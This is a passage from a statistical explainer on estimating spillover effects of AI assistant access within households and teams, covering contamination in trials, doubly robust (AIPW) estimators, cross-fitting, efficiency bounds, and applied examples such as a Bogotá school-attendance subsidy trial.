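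**Monitoring and amnesty.** Researchers can log AI use in the control group, or let participants admit to it after the study without penalty. Some then exclude the people who broke the rules, which risks the bias in the borrowing example. It is safer to keep them in and use the admissions to calculate the rate of use, but this is accurate only if people are candid. If half the partners borrowed an account and only half of those admit it, the researchers will divide the 2-point contrast by 0.75 instead of 0.5 and estimate an effect of 2.7 points instead of 4.

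No remedy removes the conflict between keeping the groups apart and observing realistic use. A two-hour session in a supervised room keeps them apart, but nobody learns a language or does a job in such a session. Over six months at home or in an office, people use the assistant as they normally would, which includes lending it. Paskov and colleagues present this as a trade-off between identifying a causal effect and reflecting real use. The trade-off is milder for spillover, because a large enough trial with several saturations can measure spillover in a realistic setting. It is as hard as they say for contamination, because if the control group can buy the same assistant, a long trial will measure the effect of a free licence rather than the effect of using the assistant.

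Readers can allow for any of this only if the published report tells them what happened, and reporting standards are thin. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which came out of consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, has a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models, and a three-page template. Under it, a report should state which model version the developer tested, what safeguards were active, how uncertain the results are, and what findings would have changed the conclusion. If the test includes a human comparison group, the report should also describe who was in it and how the researchers got them to perform.

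The checklist grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. It covers benchmarks, in which a model answers questions on its own and there are no users to affect one another. Its guidance on uplift trials is preliminary and appears only in an appendix. For a trial among people who know one another, the most useful addition would be a table of the share who used the assistant, split by whether each person had a licence and whether their partner or colleagues did. A trial of pairs would need only four numbers. With this table, a reader could tell whether use spread from licence holders to others, and whether dividing by the rate of use was legitimate.

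## How does a doubly robust estimator of spillover work?

Without a lottery, researchers measuring spillover have to adjust for whatever led some households and not others to adopt the assistant. They can predict the scores that nobody observed, or give extra weight to people whose situation is rare among households like theirs. A doubly robust estimator does both. In a large sample, it gives the right answer if either the prediction or the weighting is right, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. All three methods require consistency, partial interference, unconfoundedness and overlap, the four conditions that make Y(z, g) recoverable from observational data.

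In the earlier example of two-person households, a partner's use raises a non-user's average score from 50 to 56 and a user's from 60 to 62. Suppose partners tend to adopt together, so that both use the assistant in 20% of households, neither does in 50%, and exactly one does in 30%. Among 100 people in 50 such households, 15 are non-users living with a user and 50 are non-users living with a non-user. Each combination of own access and others' access is a cell, so these two groups are in cells (0, 1) and (0, 0). To find the spillover on non-users, researchers need the average score that the whole population would have in each of these two cells, but they observe scores in each cell for only some people.

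### Predicting the missing scores

In outcome regression, the researcher fits a model that predicts a person's score from her own access, the access of the others in her cluster, and everyone's covariates. The researcher then uses it to predict what each person would score as a non-user living with a user, whatever her real situation, and averages the predictions.

The result is accurate only if the model is. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Observational Studies with Partial Interference* (Liu, Hudgens and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a linear regression in which each person's access adds a fixed number of points. In the households, this model assumes that a partner's access helps users and non-users equally, but the true gains are 2 points for users and 6 for non-users. Fitted to a very large sample, the regression predicts 54.7 in cell (0, 1), where the truth is 56, and 50.4 in cell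 (0, 0), where the truth is 50. It therefore estimates the spillover at 4.3 points instead of 6, and adding more households would not correct the error. The researcher could add a term for couples who both use the assistant, but with a dozen covariates and teams of eight, nobody can be sure of having included every term that matters.

### Weighting by the joint propensity

The second approach uses the joint propensity score instead of a model of the scores. The joint propensity score is the probability, given the covariates, of a particular combination of a person's own access and the access of the others in her cluster. In the example, it is 0.15 for a non-user living with a user. Each person in this cell represents 1/0.15, or about 6.7, people, so the researcher divides her score by 0.15, gives everyone outside the cell a zero, and averages over all 100 people. Someone in the cell who scored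 61 adds about 407 to the sum. If the 15 people in the cell average 56, the estimate is (15 × 56 / 0.15) / 100 = 56.

The propensity has to be the joint probability of both partners' decisions. Each person has a 35% chance of using the assistant, so a researcher who treated those decisions as independent would calculate the probability that a person doesn't use it but their partner does as 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23 instead of 0.15. The weighted average would then be about 37.

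Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Tyler VanderWeele proposed weights of this kind for partial interference in 2012. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes their estimators as a generalisation of ordinary inverse weighting that replaces one person's propensity with that of a whole group. Researchers often estimate the group propensity with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each household its own unobserved inclination to adopt, so it can capture partners' tendency to adopt together.

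Even with the right propensities, the weighted estimate can vary a lot by chance. If 18 people land in the cell instead of 15, still averaging 56, the estimate becomes 67.2, and with 12 people it is 44.8. Liu and colleagues warn that such estimators are especially unstable when some propensities are close to 0 or 1, which is common under partial interference because there are so many combinations. One fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people, which in this example gives 56 however many people land in the cell. Lan Liu, Michael Hudgens and Sylvia Becker-Dreps studied stabilised weights of this kind in 2016, but these still depend on a correct propensity model.

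### Correcting the prediction

Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) starts from the prediction and uses the weights only to correct it. Qu, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Observational Studies with Heterogeneous Partial Interference*, a later version of their paper on parents, children and other types, give every person a score for the cell (z, g). Rearranged slightly, it is

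S(z, g) = μ̂(z, g) + [1{Z = z, G = g} / p̂(z, g)] × [Y − μ̂(z, g)].

Here μ̂(z, g) is a person's predicted outcome in the cell, given her covariates, p̂(z, g) is her estimated joint propensity, and 1{Z = z, G = g} equals 1 if she is in the cell and 0 otherwise. The average of S(z, g) over everyone estimates the average of Y(z, g).

The faulty regression predicts 54.7, or 55 after rounding. The non-user who lives with a user and scored 61 did 6 points better than predicted, so her AIPW score is 55 + 6/0.15 = 95. The 85 people outside the cell have no observed outcome under this condition to compare with the prediction, so their score stays at 55. The 15 people in the cell average 56, one point above the prediction, so the correction to the overall mean is (15 × 1 / 0.15) / 100 = 1. The estimate is 55 + 1 = 56, which is the true value even though the regression was wrong.

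The 95 is meaningful only as part of an average, and doesn't measure this person's ability or what she gained from her partner.

| | Weighting alone | AIPW |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the cell who scored 61 | 407 | 95 |
| Anyone outside the cell | 0 | 55 |
| Estimate with 15 people in the cell | 56 | 56 |
| Estimate with 18 people in the cell | 67.2 | 56.2 |
| Estimate with 12 people in the cell | 44.8 | 55.8 |
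| Estimate with 15 people and a propensity of 0.23 | 36.9 | 55.7 |

Weighting alone uses the same formula but predicts zero for everyone. Its corrections then account for the whole 56 points instead of one, so chance variation in the number of people in the cell affects the estimate about 56 times as much.

For cell (0, 0), the propensity is 0.5, the prediction is 50.4 and the observed average is 50, so the same steps give 50.4 − 0.4 = 50. The estimated spillover on non-users is 56 − 50 = 6 points.

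Liu and colleagues describe two other ways to combine the models. One uses the weights when fitting the regression, which forces the weighted errors to sum to zero and so builds the correction into the predictions. The other adds the inverse of the propensity to the regression as an extra covariate. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019), a tutorial on settings without interference, recommends this second method because it is easy to carry out. It also notes that when both models are right, an augmented estimator is at least as precise as a purely weighted one.

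### Why one right model is enough

Let μ and p be the true average outcome and the true propensity at given covariates X, and let μ̂ and p̂ be their fitted versions. The fitted versions can be wrong, but they depend only on X.

If the outcome model is right (μ̂ = μ), the errors Y − μ̂ average zero among people in the cell with the same X. Dividing the errors by p̂ keeps their average at zero, whatever p̂ is, so the score averages μ, as it should.

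Among people with the same X, a share p is in the cell, and their errors average μ − μ̂. If the propensity model is right (p̂ = p), the correction averages p × (μ − μ̂) / p = μ − μ̂. Adding this to the prediction gives μ̂ + (μ − μ̂) = μ.

When neither is exactly right, the same algebra gives the size of the bias:

bias = average over X of (μ − μ̂) × (p − p̂) / p̂.

The two errors multiply each other, so the bias is zero if either one is zero at every X.

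The evening class from the earlier observational example illustrates this. The chance of being a non-user living with a user, cell (0, 1), is 0.35 for the 40% of people who attend the class and 0.10 for the rest. A researcher who ignores the class predicts 61 for everyone in that cell, but attenders there average 64 and the others 54. With the right propensities, the correction is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 7 = −3, which lowers the estimate from 61 to 58.

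| Which model includes the class | Estimate of Y(0, 1) | Estimate of Y(0, 0) | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 52 | 6 |
| Outcome model only | 58 | 52 | 6 |
| Propensity model only | 61 − 3 = 58 | 50 + 2 = 52 | 6 |
| Neither | 61 | 50 | 11 |

In finite samples, each mistake also reduces precision. Park and Kang ran 1,000 simulations, each with 2,000 clusters of three or four people and a true spillover of 0.9.

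| Outcome model | Propensity model | Bias | Standard error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.001 | 0.049 | 95.9% |
| Right | Wrong | −0.001 | 0.054 | 95.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.001 | 0.091 | 95.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.062 | 0.106 | 88.3% |

A wrong propensity model did little harm here, but a wrong outcome model nearly doubled the standard error. With both wrong, the bias was mild, at about 7% of the true effect, but that figure depends on the particular mistakes Park and Kang built in.

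Regression on its own did worse in simulations by Qu and colleagues. They varied how the effect of a person's treatment depended on the number of treated neighbours, and fitted an outcome model that assumed a straight-line relationship. When that assumption was correct, 95% intervals from ordinary regression contained the truth 94.5% of the time. For three curved relationships, they contained it 14%, 15% and 0.5% of the time. Intervals from AIPW with the same outcome model contained it about 95% of the time throughout, because the propensity model was correct.

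### From one cell to a policy

A firm that licenses a random part of each team wants the average outcome when each colleague has access with probability α. Park and Kang's score estimates this Ȳ(z; α) directly. For one person it is

S(z; α) = Σ π(a) μ̂(z, a) + 1{Z = z} × [π(A) / ê] × [Y − μ̂(z, A)].

The sum runs over every possible access pattern a of the other members, and π(a) is the probability of that pattern when each of those members has access with probability α. A is the pattern that occurred. The denominator ê is the estimated probability of the entire cluster's access pattern, including the person's own access.

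In a pair, the two approaches give the same result. At α = 1/2, the score of the non-user with 61 points is (50.4 + 55)/2 + (0.5/0.15) × 6 = 72.7, which is the average of her two cell scores, 50.4 and 95. In larger clusters, the two approaches' results can differ.

| | Cell score (Qu and colleagues) | α-weighted score (Park and Kang) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Outcome when exactly g others have access | Average outcome when others have access with probability α |
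| Propensity | Own access and the number of users of each type | Exact pattern of access in the whole cluster |
| Who is interchangeable | Members of the same type | Nobody has to be |
| "Type" refers to | People, such as parents and children | Clusters, such as households of two and of three |

The earlier example, in which a team leader's access adds 8 points to a colleague's score and anyone else's adds 1, shows why the propensity matters. Suppose there is one user among the colleague's seven teammates, and half of the time it is the leader. A cell score that only counts users then puts the gain at 4.5 points, however good its models. The α-weighted score treats the seven possible users as separate patterns, which a random policy would make equally likely. It multiplies the weight on the leader's cases by (1/7)/(1/2) = 2/7 and the weight on each of the other six patterns by (1/7)/(1/12)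 = 12/7. The gain is therefore 0.5 × (2/7) × 8 + 0.5 × (12/7) × 1 = 2 points, which is the true gain from giving a licence to a colleague at random. Qu and colleagues' method gives the same answer if the researcher makes the leader a separate type. They show that the α-weighted direct effect is a special case of their framework, in which every member is a separate type and the researcher averages the cells with the policy's probabilities.

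The number of patterns to list grows quickly with group size, from 2^7 = 128 patterns of colleagues' access in a team of eight to more than 500 million in a class of 30. Liu and colleagues suggest drawing patterns at random, giving each member access with probability α, and averaging the predictions over the draws. This solves the computing problem, but each observed pattern still has a tiny probability.

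*Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference* (2023) uses a doubly robust estimator that assumes the expected outcomes in a cluster are a function of the covariates multiplied by a known function of the treatments. In the simplest case, each member's access adds its own fixed amount to a person's expected outcome, so there are 9 quantities to estimate for each person in a team of eight, instead of 256. The estimator uses this assumption in both its prediction and its correction, so neither model can make up for the error if the assumption is false. For the households at the start of this section, it would estimate a spillover of 4.3 points instead of 6, even with the right propensities and unlimited data.

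### The procedure, and why it splits by household

A researcher with data on clusters of AI users could apply these ideas in six steps.

1. Define the clusters, and decide which clusters and which people count as the same type.
2. Divide the clusters at random into two halves, separately for each cluster type, and keep everyone from a household or team in the same half.
3. Fit the outcome model and the propensity model on the first half.
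4. Use those models to calculate the scores of people in the second half. Then swap the halves and repeat.
5. Average the scores within each cluster, and then across clusters. The difference between two such averages is a direct or a spillover effect.
6. Calculate the standard error from the variation between clusters.

Steps 2 to 4 are cross-fitting, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed for data without interference and Park and Kang adapted to clusters. It allows researchers to use flexible machine-learning models safely. Without it, a model flexible enough to reproduce every score in its training data would predict exactly 61 for a person who scored 61, so her error would be zero, as would everyone else's in the cell. The correction would then be zero, and the estimate would depend entirely on how well the model predicts scores for people outside the cell. Cross-fitting avoids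 this by calculating each person's error with a model that wasn't trained on her data.

Splitting the data person by person would bring the problem back. If the sister is in one half and her brother in the other, a flexible model can learn from her result that their household had a bad month and use that to predict his result. The prediction then includes part of their shared bad luck, which no longer shows up in his error.

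Cross-fitting does not remove errors in the models, so these errors have to shrink as the data grow. The standard error falls in proportion to N^(−1/2), where N is now the number of clusters. If the bias falls more slowly, a large study gives a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so that product has to shrink faster than N^(−1/2). With 10,000 clusters, N^(−1/2) is 0.01, so two models with errors of about 0.1 each, whose product is also about 0.01, are borderline.

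This condition is much weaker than requiring one model to be that accurate alone. When both models ignore the evening class, outcome regression and AIPW both overestimate Y(0, 1) by 3 points. If better models cut every prediction error and every propensity error to a tenth of its size, the bias falls to 0.3 points for outcome regression and about 0.04 points for AIPW.

Even the weaker demand is hard to meet in large clusters. Park and Kang show that the error of kernel regression, a standard method that predicts by averaging similar cases, shrinks like N^(−2/(4 + p)), where p is the number of continuous covariates, including those of everyone in the cluster. If both models learn at this rate, the product of their errors shrinks like N^(−2/3) for pairs with one continuous covariate per person, such as age (p = 2), which is fast enough. With two covariates per person (p = 4), it shrinks like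 N^(−1/2), which is slightly too slow. For a team of eight with one covariate each (p = 8), the rate is only N^(−1/3). Qu and colleagues suggest summarising the covariates of each type by an average, which helps a great deal if only the average matters.

Step 5 also determines whose average the study reports. Averaging within clusters first gives a household of two the same weight as a household of five. When clusters differ in size, Qu and colleagues estimate the effects separately for each size and weight them by that size's share of clusters, leaving out sizes for which the comparison is impossible. For example, an estimate of the effect of having two housemates with access describes only households of three or more, because nobody in a two-person household has two housemates.

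In step 6, the standard error is √(Σ(S_c − S̄)²) / N, where S_c is the average score in cluster c and S̄ is the average over all N clusters. If the 15 people in cell (0, 1) average 56 with a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the AIPW estimate across the 50 households is 3.9 points, compared with 12.7 for unstabilised weighting. Treating people as independent would not distort the standard error in this cell, because a household can have only one non-user living with a user. In cell (0, 0), both partners are in the cell, so if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, a standard error that ignores households is about 9% too small.

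### When a lottery sets the propensities

In a randomised trial the researcher knows the propensities, so the second case of the proof always applies. For example, if a lottery gives each two-person household zero, one or two licences with equal probability, everyone has a 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 chance of having no licence while their partner has one. Park and Kang prove that the estimate remains consistent and approximately normal however slowly the outcome model approaches the truth. This holds even if the model never does, and the only drawback is then a larger standard error.

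Researchers can therefore try a complex machine-learning model in a trial without risking bias, provided that they cross-fit it. This applies only to the effects of the licences. Each person still decides whether to use her licence, so the propensity of use is unknown even in a trial, and researchers still need to correct for non-compliance.

### What one right model cannot repair

Both models use the same covariates. If nobody recorded who went to the evening class, neither model can include it, and every version of the estimator gives a spillover of 11 points instead of 6. The estimator protects against fitting the wrong curve to the right variables. An unmeasured cause of scores biases the estimate only if it is related to access. A strict teacher who affects both partners' scores, but has nothing to do with who buys the assistant, does not bias it. Qu and colleagues point out that such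 a cause changes the variance instead, and standard errors calculated from whole clusters allow for this.

Wrong clusters are just as serious. If children from different households help one another at school, as in the earlier example, the estimated spillover is 4 points instead of 6, even when the outcome and propensity models are both perfect. Wrong assumptions about how people influence one another within a cluster can also bias the estimate. Qu and colleagues simulated two types of neighbour with different influence, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An estimator that ignored interference had a bias of −0.12 in the average direct effect, one that counted all neighbours alike had a bias of −0.05, and one with the correct two types had almost none.

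Using two slightly wrong models can also be less accurate than using one. Suppose the propensity model in the first example gives 0.05 instead of 0.15. The correction triples from 1 point to 3, so the AIPW estimate is 58, which is 2 points too high. The plain regression estimate was only 1 point too low.

Weak overlap makes such accidents likely. Suppose each member of 1,250 teams of eight uses the assistant with probability 0.5, and researchers want to estimate the average score of non-users if each of their colleagues used it with probability 0.9. About 39 of the 10,000 people are non-users whose seven colleagues all use it. Each gets a weight of 0.9^7 × 256, or about 122, and together they account for nearly half of the total weight. A few unusual people among those 39 can change the estimate by several points.

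The estimator returns a number without warning even if a cell is empty. If no household in the data has two users, an outcome model that adds up the separate effects predicts 66 for such households instead of 62, as in the earlier extrapolation. With nobody in the cell, every correction is zero and the estimate stays at 66. Everyone also has the same prediction, so the scores do not vary and the standard error formula returns zero. Researchers therefore need to count the people in each cell and look at the largest weights before they read the estimate. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate less variable, but it replaces the estimated propensities with deliberately wrong ones, so for the people affected the answer again depends on the outcome model alone.

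## How precise can spillover estimates be?

In the example of 50 two-person households, AIPW estimated the average score of non-users living with a user with a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 12.7 for weighting alone. Another estimator might be more precise still. The efficiency bound, from semiparametric efficiency theory, is the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in a large sample without assuming a particular curve for how covariates relate to access or scores. A researcher with rough guesses about the propensities and the noise can calculate this bound before collecting any data, and learn whether a study of the planned size could detect a spillover.

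### The pull of one observation

The average of five test scores, 40, 50, 55, 60 and 70, is 55. The score of 70 is 15 points above the average and counts for a fifth of it, so it raises the average by 3 points, and the score of 40 lowers it by 3. An influence function gives each observation's effect before dividing by the sample size, which is +15 for the score of 70 and −15 for the score of 40. The variance of an average is the variance of these influence values divided by the number of independent observations.

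In large samples, the AIPW estimate also behaves like an average. A person's influence value is her AIPW score minus the overall mean, which is 56 here. The non-user who lived with a user and scored 61 has an AIPW score of 95, so her influence value is 39 and she moves the estimate by 0.39 points in a sample of 100. Someone outside the cell has an AIPW score of 55 and moves it by −0.01 points.

Park and Kang find the smallest possible variance by considering simplified problems in which the researcher knows everything about the population except one number. Classical statistics gives the minimum variance for each of these. The real problem is at least as hard as the hardest simplified one, because the researcher knows less, so the minimum variance in that hardest case is the bound. The influence function that attains it is called the efficient influence function. The bound covers only regular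 estimators, whose errors behave much the same when the truth shifts slightly. This excludes estimators such as one that always reports a spillover of 6 points, which has no variance and is exactly right whenever the true spillover is 6.

For the households, we estimate the spillover on non-users by comparing cell (0, 1), which has propensity 0.15, with cell (0, 0), which has propensity 0.5. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the spillover is the same for everyone, each person contributes a variance of 225/0.15 + 225/0.5 = 1,950. Averaging over two housemates halves this to 975 per household. With 50 households, the standard error is √(975/50) = 4.4 points, so a 95% interval around the true spillover of 6 points would include zero. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 433 households.

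More than three-quarters of that variance comes from the rarer cell. Halving a cell's propensity doubles its term in the variance, so no estimator can avoid the precision lost to weak overlap unless the researcher adds an assumption. Better covariates also improve precision. If an earlier test correlates at 0.8 with the final one, adjusting for it cuts the unexplained variance from 225 to 81, which improves precision as much as having 2.8 times as many households.

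### Why households count and people don't

Dividing the variance by the number of observations works only if the observations are independent, and those of housemates are not. Qu and colleagues therefore define the influence function for each cluster, here a household, as the average of its members' values. Clusters are independent of one another, so the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of clusters. Adding a third member to every household improves precision only to the extent that this person adds information the other two did not provide.

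For the direct effect when g others have access, in clusters of n interchangeable people, their bound is

V = (1/n²) Σᵢ E[ σᵢ²(1, g)/pᵢ(1, g) + σᵢ²(0, g)/pᵢ(0, g) + (βᵢ(X) − βᵢ)² ] + (1/n²) Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[ (βᵢ(X) − βᵢ)(βⱼ(X) − βⱼ) ].

Here σᵢ²(z, g) is the variance of a person's outcome that the covariates leave unexplained, pᵢ(z, g) is her joint propensity, βᵢ(X) is her expected gain given the cluster's covariates, and βᵢ is the average of that gain over all clusters. Dividing V by the number of clusters gives the variance of the estimate. The first sum is the classical bound for independent people, which is noise divided by propensity plus a term for how much gains differ. The last sum, which is there only because people are in clusters, is the covariance between different members' expected gains. The bound for a spillover effect has the same form.

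Suppose a sole user gains 16 points in half of the households and 4 in the rest, depending on a trait the researcher has measured. The variance of the gains is then 36. Estimating the sole user's gain involves propensities of 0.15 and 0.5, so the noise is again 1,950. If housemates' traits are unrelated, V is (1,950 + 36)/2 = 993. If housemates always share the trait, the covariance term adds 18 and V is 1,011.

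Qu and colleagues interpret this as a range for the effective sample size. When members' expected gains are unrelated, the effective sample size is the number of people, and the bound equals the classical one. When the gains are perfectly correlated, they write, it falls to the number of clusters. In the example it hardly falls, because the noise still averages out over the two housemates and is much larger than the variation in gains. It gets close to the number of clusters only if the noise is tiny or housemates share the noise too. The effective sample size can also exceed the number of people. If the assistant helps one housemate more in households where it helps the other less, the covariance is negative and pairs are more informative than strangers.

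### A bad week for the whole household

The covariance term contains no propensities, but only because Qu and colleagues assume that one member's outcome is independent of another's, given everyone's access and covariates. Households often violate this assumption. For example, the broadband may fail in the week before the test, or a new baby may keep both parents awake. Such a shock correlates the housemates' errors, even when it leaves the estimate unbiased. Qu and colleagues note that the theorem can still hold in that case, with a more complicated covariance term that includes the propensities.

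They reappear because a shared shock matters only when both housemates are in cells that the researcher is comparing. The table gives the standard error for 500 households, where ρ is the correlation between housemates' errors. Both housemates use the assistant in 20% of households, one does in 30% and neither does in 50%.

| Comparison | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout: (1, 1) against (0, 0) | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
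| Spillover on non-users: (0, 1) against (0, 0) | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Sole user against partner: (1, 0) against (0, 1) | 1.73 | 1.55 | 1.22 |

Shared household shocks reduce the precision of the full-rollout estimate most, because housemates are always in the same cell. At ρ = 1, the effective sample size is the number of households. The precision of the spillover estimate barely changes. Two housemates can never both be non-users living with a user, so the comparison includes both housemates only in the common cell (0, 0), which contributes little of the variance. When the researcher compares a sole user with her own partner, a shared shock affects both and cancels. But as the earlier experiments showed, that comparison gives the user's gain minus the spillover, which is not a useful quantity.

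### What extra knowledge is worth

Park and Kang's bound is for the average outcome when each colleague has access with probability α, and it allows for shared shocks from the start. For clusters of one type it is

V = E[ Σₐ w(a)ᵀ Σ(a, X) w(a) / e(a | X) + (Σₐ w(a)ᵀ g(a, X) − θ)² ].

The sums run over every pattern a of who has access in the cluster. The vector w(a) holds the weights that define the effect θ, and e(a | X) is the probability of the pattern. The vector g(a, X) holds the members' expected outcomes, and Σ(a, X) is the covariance matrix of their outcomes.

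Statisticians had proposed several estimators for these effects without knowing whether any was the best possible. Park and Kang proved that the version of AIPW proposed by Liu and colleagues is locally efficient, meaning that it reaches the bound if the formulas chosen for both the outcome model and the propensity model are right. The same holds for the mixed-effects regressions that many applied researchers already use. Cross-fitted machine learning reaches the bound without fixed formulas, as long as the models improve fast enough as the sample grows.

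Park and Kang show that knowing the exact propensities, as a researcher does in a lottery, does not lower the bound. This knowledge protects against bias, but an observational study with the same propensities and a correct model for them can be just as precise. Knowing how common each type of cluster is does help a little. In the earlier example, the sole user gains 10 points in pairs and 4 in households of four, and the two kinds of household are equally common. Learning their exact shares from a register removes a variance of 9 per household, which is small next to noise variance in the hundreds.

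Knowing that there is no interference would be worth much more, and the estimator can't discover this by itself. Park and Kang work out the case of pairs in which each person has access independently with probability p and the partner's access has no effect. In units of the outcome's unexplained variance, an ordinary estimator that ignores partners reaches a variance per pair of 1/[2p(1 − p)]. The estimator that allows for interference has

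½ × [ (1 − α)²/(1 − p)² + (α² + (1 − α)²)/(p(1 − p)) + α²/p² ].

With p = 1/2 and α = 1/2, both variances equal 2. Raising α to 0.9 increases the cautious estimator's variance to 3.3. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.99, its variance is 7.8, against 2.4 for the other estimator. The cautious estimator is still right on average, but it wastes data by giving nearly all the weight to people whose partners have access. If partners make no difference, the other people are equally good evidence.

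The formula also shows that estimates are most precise when the policy under study resembles what people already do. *Efficient difference-in-differences estimation under partial interference with incremental propensity score policies* (2026) studies a policy that multiplies each person's odds of access by a chosen factor, instead of setting everyone's probability of access to α. Doubling the odds moves someone with a 10% chance to 18% and someone with a 90% chance to 95%, so the estimate rarely depends on access patterns that hardly ever occur. The paper derives the efficient influence function and the bound for data from before and after treatment, replacing predictions of outcomes with predictions of how outcomes change. It assumes that people do not react before treatment starts and that similar treated and untreated people would have followed the same trend without treatment. However,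 an estimate of the effect of doubling the odds gives little information about the effect of a launch to everyone.

### How finely to divide a cluster

Every distinction a researcher draws between cluster members leaves fewer people in each cell. Qu and colleagues order the possible structures from no interference, to counting treated members, to counting them by type, to letting every member matter separately. Moving along this list reduces both bias and precision.

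The trade-off appears in a trial of two-person households where a coin toss decides each person's access. The researcher wants to estimate the gain from access for someone whose partner has none, which is 10 points. She can compare only people whose partner has no access, which is correct on average but uses half of the sample. Or she can compare everyone and ignore their partners' access, which gives 8 points on average. The table shows each method's typical error, the square root of the average squared distance from 10.

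| Households | Separate cells | Everyone pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 108 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The wrong model gives estimates closer to the truth than the correct model does in a small trial, but further from it in a large one. Its confidence intervals are also misleading in a large trial. With 1,000 households, its 95% interval contains the true value of 10 only about one time in six.

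Researchers face a similar choice when they divide clusters into types of household. In Park and Kang's simulations of clusters of three and four people, unnecessarily splitting the two sizes into four types raised the standard error of the spillover from 0.049 to 0.059. Treating both sizes as one type produced a bias of about 0.02 and an even larger standard error, 0.074. Combining unlike clusters can therefore increase both the bias and the standard error, because the differences between them end up as noise.

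Qu and colleagues propose choosing the structure with statistical tests. A researcher estimates the effects under the finer structure, then tests whether the effects that a coarser structure would merge are equal. For example, to decide whether a team leader needs a separate type, the researcher would compare the gain when the only colleague with access is the leader with the gain when it is an ordinary member. The standard error comes from a variance estimator that matches similar observations.

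The choice of comparison can decide the result. In one of Qu and colleagues' simulated settings, clusters contain two types of neighbour. One treated neighbour of either type raises the gain from a person's own treatment by the same amount, but one of each type raises it by more than two of the same type do. A researcher who compared only one treated neighbour of the first type with one of the second would find no difference and treat the two types as one. She would discover the mistake only by comparing two treated neighbours of the same type with one of each.

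A test can also miss a difference because the sample is small. Suppose 98 people have the leader as the only other user and 98 have an ordinary member. The standard error of the difference is 2.1 points. A test would nearly always detect the 7-point gap in the earlier leader example, but it would usually miss a 2-point gap, and the researcher would then merge two types that differ. If she estimates the effect from the same data, the reported interval doesn't account for her having used those data to decide which types to merge. Testing on half of the clusters and estimating on the other half avoids this problem but increases the standard error.

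### Cash for school attendance in Bogotá

Park and Kang applied their cross-fitted estimator to a trial in two areas of Bogotá, San Cristobal and Suba. Enrolled students got a cash subsidy if they attended school at least 80% of the time in a month. A lottery picked individual students within groups defined by area, type of school, gender and grade, so some families had several enrolled children and others one or none. The analysis covers 2,129 students in 1,010 households. The outcome is students' self-reported attendance rate. The propensities came from the lottery, and an ensemble of machine-learning methods predicted attendance.

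Depending on the saturation, the variance was 68 to 109 times smaller than that of an inverse-weighted estimator that Lan Liu and colleagues published in 2016, so the standard errors were 8 to 10 times smaller. Inverse weighting would have needed about 69,000 to 110,000 households to match that precision.

Gains of this size depend heavily on the outcome and on the estimator used for comparison. Suppose attendance averages 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a quarter of students are in the cell of interest. Treating students as independent, raw inverse weighting has a variance of (90² + 10²)/0.25 − 90² = 24,700 per student, and AIPW with a prediction of 90 for everyone has 10²/0.25 = 400. The ratio is 62, even though the prediction uses no covariates. Subtracting 90 from every attendance rate before weighting and adding it back afterwards would give the same variance as AIPW.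 For the language test, with an average of 56 and a standard deviation of 15, the ratio is 11. Dividing the raw weighted total by the sum of the weights also removes most of AIPW's advantage.

So the factor of 68 is due more to the weakness of raw weighting when outcomes are high and vary little than to how much machine learning can extract from covariates. Compared with a stabilised estimator, the gain would be closer to a factor of two for an outcome whose covariates explain half the variance, which is still like doubling the number of households.

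The estimated effect of enrolling a student on that student's own attendance was mostly positive, and it was significant when the share enrolled in Suba was high. In San Cristobal, the estimated spillover on students who were not enrolled was negative at low saturations and positive at high ones, which Park and Kang call "phase-transition behavior". They measured the spillover against the saturation of the original trial, 63% in San Cristobal and 45% in Suba, rather than a household with nobody enrolled, so even a spillover that helps at every level would change sign. In the language example, a partner's access never does any harm, yet the spillover on non-users relative to a saturation of 0.63 is 6 × (0.2 − 0.63) = −2.6 points at a saturation of 0.2 and +1.6 points at 0.9. The sign change therefore doesn't show that having a few enrolled siblings discourages a child from attending, but the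 pattern does suggest that attendance among students who were not enrolled rose with the share of siblings who were.

There are also fewer data at the lowest saturations than one might expect from 1,010 households. Two-child households were well spread, with 127 having no enrolled child, 408 having one and 376 having two. But only three of the 92 three-child households had no enrolled child. Estimates for children in larger families when no sibling is enrolled therefore depend almost entirely on the outcome model. Park and Kang's model draws on data from other households by grouping the share of enrolled siblings into four levels, which is an assumption about how siblings affect one another.

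### Friends, alcohol and parents in prison

In an observational study, treatment isn't assigned by lottery, so the propensities must be estimated. Qu and colleagues applied their estimators to Add Health, a long-running survey of American adolescents, to estimate how regular drinking affects a student's own academic performance and how parental imprisonment affects the well-being of other adolescents through spillover. Suppose a survey of this kind yields 8,000 clusters of three, or 24,000 people. If the covariances are not negative, its effective sample size is between 8,000 and 24,000, so the standard error can vary by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7.

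For spillover, the propensities matter more than that factor. If 10% of the 24,000 people in the survey were treated, independently of one another, about 17,500 would be untreated with two untreated companions, and only about 216 would be untreated with two treated companions. The standard error of the difference between these groups would be about 0.07 standard deviations, almost all of it due to the smaller group, so adding people to the larger group would barely reduce it.

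The bound also does not establish whether the adjustment was sufficient. Students who drink may seek out friends who drink, and a parent's imprisonment often comes with poverty that affects the whole neighbourhood. The method corrects for both only as far as the recorded covariates capture them.

### A few large departments

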